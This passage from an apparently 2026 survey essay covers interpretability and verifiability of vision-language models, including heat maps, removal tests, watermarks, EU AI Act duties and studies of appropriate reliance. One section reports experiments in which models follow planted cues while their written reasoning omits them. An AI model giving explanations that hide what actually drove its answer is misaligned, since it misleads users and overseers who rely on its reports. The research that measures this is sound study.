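Pictures in a chain of thought raise the same issue. Sheffield and colleagues would count generated pictures as readable if the model uses them as people use pictures and its training doesn't directly adjust them to suit later steps. But generating pictures is slow; *Visual-OPSD* reports that ThinkMorph took 142.8 seconds per question with them and 10.0 without. *Oddin* (2026) avoids this delay by replacing each intermediate picture with a block of internal vectors. The vectors draw on the parts of the input that the picture was meant to show, so researchers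 can recover some of what the model did, but an ordinary user no longer has a picture to check.

### What the view gives up and what it gains

Rudin's interpretable models are fixed, so two people who disagree about a risk score can look at the same table and check the arithmetic. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, object that an explanation given in conversation is hard to reproduce or compare with another because it depends on the path the conversation took. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which people could share and criticise. But two doctors who asked different questions could still receive different summaries of the same diagnosis.

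Explanations in words can cover far more outputs, because nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, as Guide Labs did for Steerling-8B, and a user can ask about any sentence in a report. The principle that people should keep revising their measure of interpretability also becomes easier to follow, because a user who doesn't understand an explanation can say so and get another one immediately. The principle about trust becomes harder to follow, because a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

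Chains of thought give some support to Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, because models generally answer better when they write out their reasoning. That support would weaken if unreadable vectors did the same job faster, as developers may find. A developer who keeps the opaque serial depth low anyway is constraining the model's design, much as Rudin recommends, but this limits only where the reasoning can happen, not its content.

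## The view that people should check the output and its sources

A doctor who can see the X-ray can check a model's report of a fracture without knowing how the model found it. Some researchers think this kind of check is often all a person needs. On this view, developers should focus less on explaining how a model works and more on making its output easy to check.

### Why checking might be enough

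Even Rudin accepts black boxes where a person can verify or correct the result. She gave AIhub the example of software that outlines organs in medical scans. A doctor can see where the line strays from the edge of the liver and move it back without knowing why the software put it there. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin proposes banning black boxes in high-stakes decisions, except where people can easily check the results.

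Schneider requires explanations of generative systems to be verifiable, partly because language models write fluently even when they are wrong. If people trust explanations they can't verify, a bad one may lead them to reject a correct answer or miss a mistake.

Fok and Weld go furthest, arguing in *In Search of Verifiability* that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to someone deciding whether to accept an AI system's advice, and that an explanation helps only if it makes the advice easier to verify. They compare this with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous number of attempts to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

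Their everyday example is a maze. An AI system reports that a route to the exit exists and highlights it, and a person can check the route in seconds by following the line. If the line reaches the exit, the route is valid even if the system found it by luck or the line has nothing to do with how it searched. Most explanations don't let people check the answer this way. For example, if software highlights the words that led it to classify a review as positive, the reader learns what influenced the classification but still has to judge the review.

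The maze also shows a problem with the argument. A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid route doesn't rule one out. If the system reports that there is no way out, it has no route to highlight, so the person has to search the maze to check the answer.

### When checking saves time

Suppose a task takes time $t$ by hand and checking the AI's version takes time $c$. The person rejects a share $p$ of the outputs and does those tasks themselves. The average time per task is then $c + pt$, so checking saves time only if

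$$c < (1-p)\,t$$

If a task takes ten minutes by hand and a quarter of the model's outputs fail, checking an output has to take less than seven and a half minutes to save time. This assumes that the check catches every error and that a rejected output is useless. Rudin's organ outlines are a more favorable case, because the doctor can keep most of the outline and correct the rest.

Checking a generated picture of a horse beside a red barn takes a second or two. Checking a picture of a market square as it looked in 1900 takes much longer, because someone has to find old photographs to compare it with. People also ask for pictures of things they don't understand. A student who asks for a diagram of the heart may not notice that a valve is in the wrong place. To find out, the student would need a textbook diagram, and could have used that instead of the generated one.

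### Linked sources

Many systems support their answers with links. Schneider describes software that searches the web, adds what it finds to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from that material. The software can then attach a link to each sentence of the answer. The links show readers where to look for support, but they don't prove that the model relied on those pages.

A reader can check the height of a tower in seconds if the link opens at the right sentence, but if it opens a 300-page report with no page number, checking may take longer than looking the fact up elsewhere. The linked page may also be wrong, or may not support the model's claim. Fok and Weld count an extracted passage as verification only when it answers a factual question and comes from a trusted source. Accurate links can still mislead if the model has left out a page that contradicts them.

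When the question is about a picture, a source may verify only part of the answer. Suppose a model identifies the mushroom in a photograph as a chanterelle and links to a field guide that correctly lists chanterelles as edible. The link doesn't verify that the mushroom in the photograph is a chanterelle, and a mistake about that could be dangerous.

### Boxes around the evidence

Region grounding ties an answer to a place in the image. Typically, a model trained on pictures with marked objects outputs the coordinates of a box, and the software draws it. If the model answers "yes" to "Is the mug red?" but the box is around a red kettle, the user can spot the mistake immediately.

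A box around the right mug doesn't prove that the model used the mug to reach its answer. The model could have drawn the box, or written a justification, even if the kettle had caused the answer. Someone who only wants to know the mug's colour can look inside the box, but a developer who wants the model to work in other kitchens needs to know whether it used the mug.

Boxes work less well when the evidence isn't all in one place. A radiologist judges whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so a box around the heart leaves out half of the comparison. Boxes also can't help a user who doesn't know what to look for. A patient could look at a correctly marked shadow on a lung and still not know whether it was pneumonia.

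### When checking means doing the task again

A model's chest X-ray report might describe a shadow in the right lung and rule out a collapsed lung, fluid and broken ribs. If the model draws a box around the shadow, a radiologist can find it quickly. To check each of the other findings, the radiologist has to examine every place where the problem could be. If the model missed a problem and didn't mention it, the report has no sentence about it to check. A radiologist who wants to be sure that the report is complete therefore has to read the whole X-ray, so the model saves them little work beyond typing.

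An hour of video raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a model summarises a recorded meeting in ten sentences and links each to a 30-second clip. Watching all the clips takes five minutes and should expose most invented or distorted statements. But the clips cannot confirm a claim that nobody objected to the budget, or reveal that the model left out the most important decision. To be sure of either, someone has to go through the whole hour. Searching a transcript is faster, but a transcript omits gestures and slides, and it may need checking too if a model wrote it.

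Checking takes the least work for a specific claim that something is present, and often takes as much work as the task itself for claims that something is absent or that an answer is complete. Developers could at least mark which sentences a reader can confirm from a clip or a bounding box and which would require a full search.

### Faults that no single output shows

Agarwal's imagined pneumonia model ignored the X-ray and relied on the word "cough" in the patient's notes. If a patient with a cough does have pneumonia, a doctor who checks the X-ray will confirm the diagnosis without discovering the shortcut. The model will then be wrong about the next patient who has a cough but clear lungs. The doctor would catch that mistake by checking every X-ray, but then the model wouldn't save much work. If the doctor stops checking after confirming fifty answers, they would miss it.

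Some faults appear only across many outputs. Each picture of a nurse may fit its prompt, and a user would have to generate dozens before noticing that nearly all of them show women. A picture can also fit its prompt while closely copying a photograph the user has never seen, and someone could detect the copying only by searching the training data.

For this reason, Fok and Weld restrict their argument to individual decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug a model or predict whether it will work on new cases.

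Published documentation can warn people about some of these faults. Developers often release a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses, and some also describe the training data. A hospital might learn from the card that the developer tested the model only on adults, which checking the output for one child's X-ray would not reveal. Schneider also wants a record of "lineage", meaning who supplied the data and who built or altered the model, since several companies may have contributed to one system.

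Documentation covers only what the developer chose to test and report, and it goes out of date when the developer changes the model. It also describes the model in general, so a reader who learns from a model card that the error rate is 5% still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Provenance records and watermarks

Other techniques help people find out where a picture or text came from. A provenance record is information attached to a file about which tool made or edited it, and when. The tool combines the record with the file's contents and uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can detect whether someone has altered the file or the record. But a screenshot copies the picture without the record. And a valid signature shows only who signed the file, so a generated X-ray could have an accurate record even though the patient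 doesn't exist.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when the attached record is lost. In pictures, it usually consists of tiny changes to the pixels. In one common design for text, a secret key and the previous word split the vocabulary into two random halves before each new word. The software nudges the model towards one half, the "green" words, without a reader noticing. Someone with the key counts the green words $g$ in a passage of $T$ words and measures how far they exceed the half expected by chance:

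$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

If 65% of a 200-word passage is green, $g$ is 130 and $z$ is about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 unmarked passages of that length would score that high. A 20-word passage with the same share has 13 green words and a $z$ of about 1.3, which about 13% of unmarked passages would reach. Short passages therefore give weak evidence. Paraphrasing also weakens the evidence, because the new words come from both halves of the vocabulary.

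The EU's voluntary code of practice for marking AI-generated content combines these techniques. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that, according to the code, no single technique yet meets all the legal requirements for content that people may share online, so most content needs at least two layers. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) identifies these as signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Companies that sign the code also promise to keep existing metadata marks, where feasible, when someone feeds marked content into their systems. But IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that the measure on making provenance information transparent is optional.

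According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nemko Digital reports Anthropic's warning that detecting one of its marks means only that Claude may have processed the material, and that a missing mark doesn't show that a person made it.

Rudin expects watermarks to be easy to remove and thinks that people who want to deceive will use generators that don't add them. She still wants the law to require watermarks wherever possible, but she would also require phone companies, social media platforms and other large suppliers of information to disclose its source. Disclosing sources seems more promising for news and phone calls than for medical reports, because the doctor usually knows which system wrote the report and wants to know whether it is right.

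### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains duties to disclose the use of AI and a separate right to an explanation. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. The table combines the Act's provisions with the dates in the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

| Duty | Who must act | Position in December 2026 |
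|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them (Article 50(2)) | Provider | In force since 2 August for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| Tell people when a system infers their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits (Article 50(3)) | Deployer | In force since 2 August 2026 |
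| Label deepfakes and some published text (Article 50(4)) | Deployer | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Explain certain decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86) | Deployer | Unamended, but the high-risk rules it depends on start on 2 December 2027 |

Article 50 does not require anyone to explain why a model produced an output, so a provider can comply fully even if nobody understands its model. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the purpose of the article's duties as reducing deception and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

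The duties also have exceptions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers needn't mark source code or the results of standard editing. Deployers must label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. A spell-check doesn't count as a review. For this kind of text, a careful human check can therefore replace the label, much as Rudin accepts one in place of an interpretable model.

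Article 86 comes closer to requiring an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on certain high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants. If such a decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device, so a patient generally couldn't use it to ask why software had reported a fracture.

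The Digital Omnibus didn't amend Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But it postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. When those rules start, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. People therefore probably can't enforce the right as of December 2026, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

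Article 86 won't require an explanation of a model's internal computation, even once it takes effect. A bank might comply by explaining that it refused a loan because of a low credit score, which mainly reflected missed payments. But if the score came from a black box, the bank would need some way to find out that missed payments had lowered it.

Regulators can ask for more than the public can. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to and explanations of the systems it supervises, including those a company has built on its own general-purpose model. Such an order does not entitle users to see the explanations.

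## Whether explanations show what the model actually used

The five views disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Fok and Weld think it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to accept an answer, while defenders of heat maps, circuits, concepts and written reasoning each hope that their kind of explanation can be faithful. Researchers have tested whether some of these kinds of explanation are faithful, with mixed results.

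### Removing what the explanation marks as important

The usual test of faithfulness is the removal test that Agarwal recommends. If an explanation is faithful, changing whatever it marks as important should also change the output.

A drop in accuracy isn't enough, because almost any damage to a picture lowers accuracy a little. The test therefore needs a control, usually a random change of equal size. If $A_{-H}$ is the model's accuracy without the highlighted parts and $A_{-R}$ is its accuracy without the same number of random parts, the explanation deserves credit only for the difference:

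$$\text{excess drop} = A_{-R} - A_{-H}$$

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a vision-language model with a visual grounder, a component whose attention picks out regions of the image. The model correctly answered 83.8% of the questions in V\* Bench, which are about small details in large photographs. Masking random regions reduced this to 77.7%, and masking the regions that the grounder attended to reduced it to 36.5%. The 41.2-point difference between the two is strong evidence that the model needed those regions. Without the random masking for comparison, a six-point drop from masking the regions in a meaningless attention map might have seemed to show that the model used them.

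Random patches are a weak control, though, because hiding them leaves small holes all over the picture, and the neighbouring patches often show the same object. Highlighted patches tend to form a solid block that can hide an object completely. Hiding a block of the same shape elsewhere in the picture would be a fairer comparison.

### Early checks on heat maps and attention

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for heat maps used to explain image classifiers. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some maps changed, as they should, but others still traced the object's outline, much as edge-detection software would. Those maps couldn't have been explaining what the network had learned.

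Agarwal cites work from 2019 in which researchers altered the attention weights of language models without changing their predictions. If a model can give the same answer with very different attention maps, it is hard to call any one of them the reason for that answer.

Such checks can rule out a method but can't prove that it works. A heat map might change completely when the model's weights are randomized and still highlight the wrong things in the trained model.

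### Object tokens against gradients

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran the removal test on LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They replaced the visual tokens at an object's position with an average token computed from 50,000 other pictures, then asked the model about the object. Its ability to identify objects fell by more than 70% when they removed the object's tokens and the adjacent ones. The drop was smaller when they removed a similar number of the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest.

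Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, repeated the comparison on 2,248 objects, using two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5. The models had to name the objects in a photograph and, in a separate task, give the coordinates of a box around one of them. The table shows each model's percentage score after the researchers removed different sets of tokens.

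| Model and task | Nothing removed | Random tokens | Highest gradients | Object's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, naming | 58.1 | 56.6 | 44.0 | 19.4 |
| LLaVA 7B, locating | 35.3 | 35.1 | 15.8 | 5.9 |
| LLaVA 13B, naming | 65.3 | 63.9 | 49.2 | 31.4 |
| LLaVA 13B, locating | 47.0 | 45.3 | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| InternVL 8B, naming | 83.3 | 83.0 | 71.0 | 33.2 |
| InternVL 8B, locating | 72.6 | 70.5 | 16.2 | 11.3 |

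Agarwal cites Neo and colleagues' result as evidence that gradient explanations don't work for multimodal models, but the newer figures support a milder conclusion. For naming, the gradient-ranked tokens had an excess drop of 12 to 15 points, so they clearly mattered more than random ones. The excess drop for the object's own tokens was 32 to 50 points, so the gradients missed most of what the model needed. The gradients did much better for locating objects, especially in InternVL, where the tokens they ranked highest came close to matching the object's own.

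The comparison was also somewhat biased against gradients. Both teams kept only photographs in which the model recognised the object and stopped recognising it when they hid or erased it, so removing the object's tokens was almost certain to hurt the model's performance. Gradients also score each token separately. If thirty tokens carry information about the same dog, removing the ten with the highest scores may leave enough information for the model to name it.

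These experiments ease the worry that LLaVA's encoder mixes information between patches so thoroughly that a position in the token grid means little. Most of the information about an object seems to stay where the object is. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also copied random tokens from inside the object into the positions around it, and the model's predicted box grew to match. I think this test is more worth imitating than removal, because the damage from removing tokens can lower a score for many reasons, while a box growing by the expected amount is hard to explain as an accident.

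### What an attention map leaves out

Attention maps often mark regions that a model needs, but they don't show whether the model used them well. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common intuition that a sharply focused map is a sign of a reliable answer. Across 3,090 cases from three families of small models, the correlation between focused attention and a correct answer was 0.001. Yet masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

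A model can attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly, as *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found in several models. Highlighting the regions that the deeper layers attend to improved the answers without further training, which suggests that attention does help locate the relevant evidence.

A training experiment from October 2026 shows that an attention map may reveal little of a model's improvement. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to train a model with 3 billion parameters to play simple visual games. In FrozenLake, where the player must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, the model's success rate rose from 16% to 78%. Its accuracy on questions about still pictures from the games, such as how many holes there were, rose by up to about 11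 points.

To find the source of the improvement, they trained small classifiers to predict the answers from the model's internal activity. For FrozenLake, the accuracy of classifiers on the image encoder stayed between 66% and 69% throughout the model's training, while the accuracy of those on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The encoder apparently supplied no more usable information than before, but the language model made better use of it. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, unless "perception" refers only to what the encoder does.

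The attention to each image token, relative to the average token, rose only from 0.340 to 0.358. Few people would notice that on a heat map. To test whether it mattered, Zhang and colleagues took the untrained model and added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of image tokens in its deeper layers:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}} + \lambda M\right)V$$

Here $M$ is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. Boosting the image tokens raised accuracy on the FrozenLake questions from 28.9% to 33.9%, while boosting the text tokens lowered it to 23.3%. In the other three games, boosting the image tokens raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. More attention to the image helps, but it accounts for only part of what the model learned.

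### False about the picture or false about the model

A model's written reasoning can misdescribe the picture or misdescribe how the model reached its answer, and researchers often use the same name for both failures. If a model answers "yes" because of a red kettle but writes "The mug has a red glaze", its justification can be true of the picture and still be misleading about the model. If the mug is blue but the model encodes it as red and answers "yes" for that reason, the same sentence is false about the picture but a fair account of why the model answered "yes".

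Finding the first mistake requires an experiment on the model, while anyone can find the second by comparing the sentence with the picture. Several papers with "faithfulness" in their titles mainly measure whether the reasoning matches the picture.

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split models' reasoning into steps and had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether each step that described the picture was correct. They tested four models with 7 billion parameters on questions that require close attention to pictures. For one model, ThinkLite-VL, between 8% and 22% of the descriptive steps were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

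Some chains with wrong steps still ended in the right answer. In one example given to annotators, a model compared two solutions by counting five particles in one and four in the other, and one of its descriptions was wrong. A miscount like that need not change which solution has more, so the model may have used the wrong number and still answered correctly. A right answer after a wrong step therefore doesn't show that the model ignored its written reasoning.

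Uppaal and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flag wrong steps, which the first model then rewrote. On the MMVP benchmark, this cut ThinkLite-VL's share of wrong steps from 8.4% to 1.7% and raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 39.7%. When ThinkLite-VL had to flag its own mistakes, the share fell only to 6.5%. About 40% of the flagged steps remained wrong after three attempts, and another model's accuracy fell by three points. The detector and the judge were also closely related models, so they could miss the same errors. The method made the reasoning more accurate about the pictures, but Uppaal and colleagues didn't test whether the reasoning also became a better account of what the model actually used.

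Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, made mistakes easier to detect by using 3,000 pairs of pictures with known differences, such as an object changing colour, moving or disappearing. Of the 12 models they tested, GLM-4.5V did best at noticing that pictures with several differences weren't the same, with 92.5%, but it scored only 58.3% for how well its reasoning matched the actual differences.

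In some cases, the attention map highlighted the object that had changed while the text gave it the wrong attribute. Lv and colleagues interpret this as a rationalisation that overrides the evidence. That may be right, but attention to a car doesn't prove that the model encoded the car's colour correctly. The model could have attended to the right place, encoded the wrong colour and accurately reported the colour it had encoded. Copying the colour information from another run, as in the blue-banana experiments, would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

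They also asked each model whether two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5% of easy pairs and 23% of hard ones. But InternVL2.5-8B contradicted itself less on hard pairs (13%) than on easy ones (33%), so harder pictures don't reliably produce more contradictions. Their remedy, SAGE, strengthens attention to the image and favours words whose scores depend on the relevant regions. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the share of consistent answers only from 38.2% to 43.8%, and the match between reasoning and evidence only from 29.5% to 33.7%.

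### Changing the pictures in a chain of thought

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether the crops in a visual chain of thought affect the answers of two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one condition, they replaced each crop with one from the wrong place and left the written steps unchanged. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the written steps. The table shows the change in accuracy on V\* Bench in percentage points.

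| Model | Wrong crop | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' own model | −3.7 | −17.8 |

The wrong crops had an effect on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner that was too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing the crops with random noise also had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models make little use of the visual steps.

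The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it measures only the crop's direct effect on the answer, not its effect through the text. A model might crop the picture, write "the cart is green" because of the crop, and then answer from that sentence. If the researchers swap the crop but leave the sentence, the answer will probably stay the same, even though the original crop determined it. The model can also still see the full photograph throughout the test.

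The two changes also weren't equally strong. GPT-4o's mistake had to support one of the wrong options, while the misplaced crop usually showed something irrelevant. A matched test would recolour the cart in the crop to support the same wrong option as the altered text.

Liu and colleagues blame training that rewards these models for making crops, whether or not the crops are useful. They therefore trained a model with an extra reward, which it gets only if another model can answer the question from the crops alone. The reward is larger for smaller crops. On V\* Bench, the new model's crops were sufficient in 76% of cases, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner, according to GPT-4o. Human annotators found a similar improvement.

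The crops became much better evidence about the picture, but their direct effect on the answer grew only from 1.6 to 3.7 points. On two harder sets of high-resolution photographs, the overall effect was under 2 points and not statistically significant. The remedy mostly gives people better evidence to check, and does much less to show that the model relied on that evidence.

A model's written claim to be looking at an image again deserves similar suspicion. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) found that such claims hardly changed attention to the image in Qwen3-VL models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, whereas another turn in the conversation increased it sharply. Attention to an image doesn't prove that the model used it, but a claim to have checked the image again should come with some change in how the model processes it.

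### Admitting to a cue and following it anyway

Another way to test written reasoning is to plant a known influence and check whether the model mentions it. In November 2026, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues did this with pictures of coloured polygons in *Beyond What They Say*. They asked for a polygon's colour and added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong option. Then they added a written hint endorsing the same option. They counted only pictures for which the model had answered correctly without any cue, so a switch to the endorsed option is good evidence that the cue caused it.

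| Model | Pictures | Followed the cue: marks only → marks and hint | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |

Three of the four models mentioned the cues more often but also made more mistakes. If a developer measured only how often Qwen2.5-VL followed a cue without mentioning it, the model would seem to have improved greatly. On recoloured photographs, both kinds of failure increased in all four models.

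An explanation can also mention one cue and omit another. When Qwen2.5-VL made 49 mistakes with both cues present, 35 of its explanations mentioned only the written hint and 6 mentioned neither cue. Readers of those 35 would not learn that the picture had also been marked. Commercial models varied as widely in whether they mentioned the cues. On one task, a GPT-6 model followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On another, a Gemini 3.5 model followed them in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned them every time.

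Asking models to describe the evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering did not reliably reduce mistakes. On 40 polygon pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures fell from six to none, but it still got 39 answers wrong. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks, mistakes increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues then replaced the misleading reasoning with reasoning that Qwen2.5-VL had written for the same picture without cues. This raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 30 out of 50. But giving the model only its earlier answer, without the reasoning, raised it to 38. When they gave the model the reasoning with the answer removed, it got only one right.

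That result should change how people interpret tests that edit a chain of thought. An answer may change because the new text names a different answer, not because the model followed the argument. This could explain much of the effect of Liu and colleagues' edited text, although they tested different models. The stripped-down reasoning consisted mostly of general remarks about strategy, so more informative reasoning might still help.

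### What the results do for each view

Heat maps contain information about what a model uses, but a tidy map isn't enough evidence on its own. A developer who publishes one should also report how much more removing the highlighted regions harms the model's performance than removing random ones. The method can matter as much as the model. In InternVL, gradients nearly matched the object's tokens when the task was locating objects, but missed most of what the model needed to name them.

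Experiments with strong controls support the case for studying internal computation. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traces how a model chooses which panel of a picture to describe next, and identifies 32 attention heads that direct it to the right panel. Copying these heads' queries from another run changed the answer to that run's panel. Copying activity from random heads did so in at most 3.8% of cases. Unlike a removal test, this method predicts which answer the model will switch to, but only for a narrow task that the researchers designed.

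The results are worse for models that explain themselves, though less bad than some of the papers suggest. Text in a chain of thought can strongly affect an answer, but perhaps mainly because it states that answer. Most of the models tested were small, and most of the questions were simple enough to answer without written steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument about opaque serial depth gives little reason to expect the models to depend on those steps. Someone should repeat these tests on long visual problems with the strongest models of late 2026.

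Rudin can argue that if developers build an explanation into the computation, they don't have to guess afterwards whether the model used it. The visual grounder's large excess drop fits that argument. But the cropped pictures were also built into the reasoning, and changing them had little direct effect. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's demand that supposedly interpretable models face the same tests as any others.

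Fok and Weld's argument is least affected when an explanation doesn't show what the model used, because an accurate crop helps a person check an answer even if the model ignored the crop. Liu and colleagues' training produced crops of this kind.

A prediction contest could settle much of the dispute over faithfulness. Researchers would train a vision-language model with a concept bottleneck, so that every kind of explanation was available for the same answers, and plant a shortcut in some of its training data. Four groups would each receive one kind of explanation: a heat map, a circuit, the concept scores or the chain of thought. Before anyone edited the pictures, each group would predict how the answers would change if a mug were turned blue, a kettle were removed, or an irrelevant object the size of the kettle were removed instead. A fifth group would make the same predictions after seeing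 only the questions and answers. If a group couldn't beat the fifth, its explanations would have given it no useful information about what the model used.

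## Whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately

An explanation can accurately describe what a model used to reach its answer without helping people judge that answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, a useful explanation helps them rely on the model appropriately. The experiments with general users mostly test explanations in words, so they are more relevant to self-explanation and linked sources than to circuits or concept bottlenecks.

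### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its users accept 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and give the opposite answer to the rest. The developer then adds explanations that persuade users to accept 90% of each. The table shows the results for this system and for one that gets 40 right. All the numbers are invented.

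| AI's right answers | Share accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Users' correct answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70% | 56 | 6 | 62 | 14 |
| 80 | 90% | 72 | 2 | 74 | 18 |
| 40 | 70% | 28 | 18 | 46 | 42 |
| 40 | 90% | 36 | 6 | 42 | 54 |

With the better system, the explanations raise users' accuracy from 62 to 74. A developer could truthfully advertise this gain, but users also accept 18 errors instead of 14 and are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the worse system, the same explanations lower accuracy from 46 to 42.

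If $q$ is the share of answers the AI gets right, $r$ the share of right answers that users accept, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

A merely persuasive explanation raises $r$ and $w$ by the same amount, so it improves accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. To support appropriate reliance, an explanation has to widen the gap between $r$ and $w$. If users of the better system accepted 90% of its right answers and only 50% of its wrong ones, they would get 82 questions right, compared with 80 if they accepted everything.

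Accuracy also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. With the better system, the persuasive explanations lead people to accept 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. That is a net benefit unless accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it easily might if the error is a missed tumour.

### What the link between explanations and trust shows

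Many researchers have measured trust instead of reliance. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies, mainly of non-generative systems. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust, though they call the correlation moderate.

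The correlation can't show whether the trust was deserved, because it relates explanations to people's attitudes without accounting for whether the AI was right. In the invented example, explanations might well raise trust in the system that gets 40 questions right as much as in the one that gets 80 right. A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust, so a study in which explanations worked perfectly could lower the correlation.

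Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", presenting selected facts to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", giving people everything relevant and letting them decide. Rudin's principle that interpretability lets people decide whether to trust a system describes only trust empowerment, whereas the combined correlation covers both.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

A better test is to vary whether the AI is right and count how often people follow it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. (They are not the team that proposed agentic interpretability.) Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and saw an answer to each from a fictional assistant called Theta.

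The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once and never learned which answers were right. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both the right and the wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
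|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. With links, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. The negative differences in the table arise because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

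Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without links, explanations for right answers averaged 5.52 and those for wrong answers averaged 5.51. People found the explanations about equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong.

Links did better, since they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 69.2% correctly with links alone and 74.2% with both. The explanation would then look like an improvement, although people would still accept more of the wrong answers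 than with links alone.

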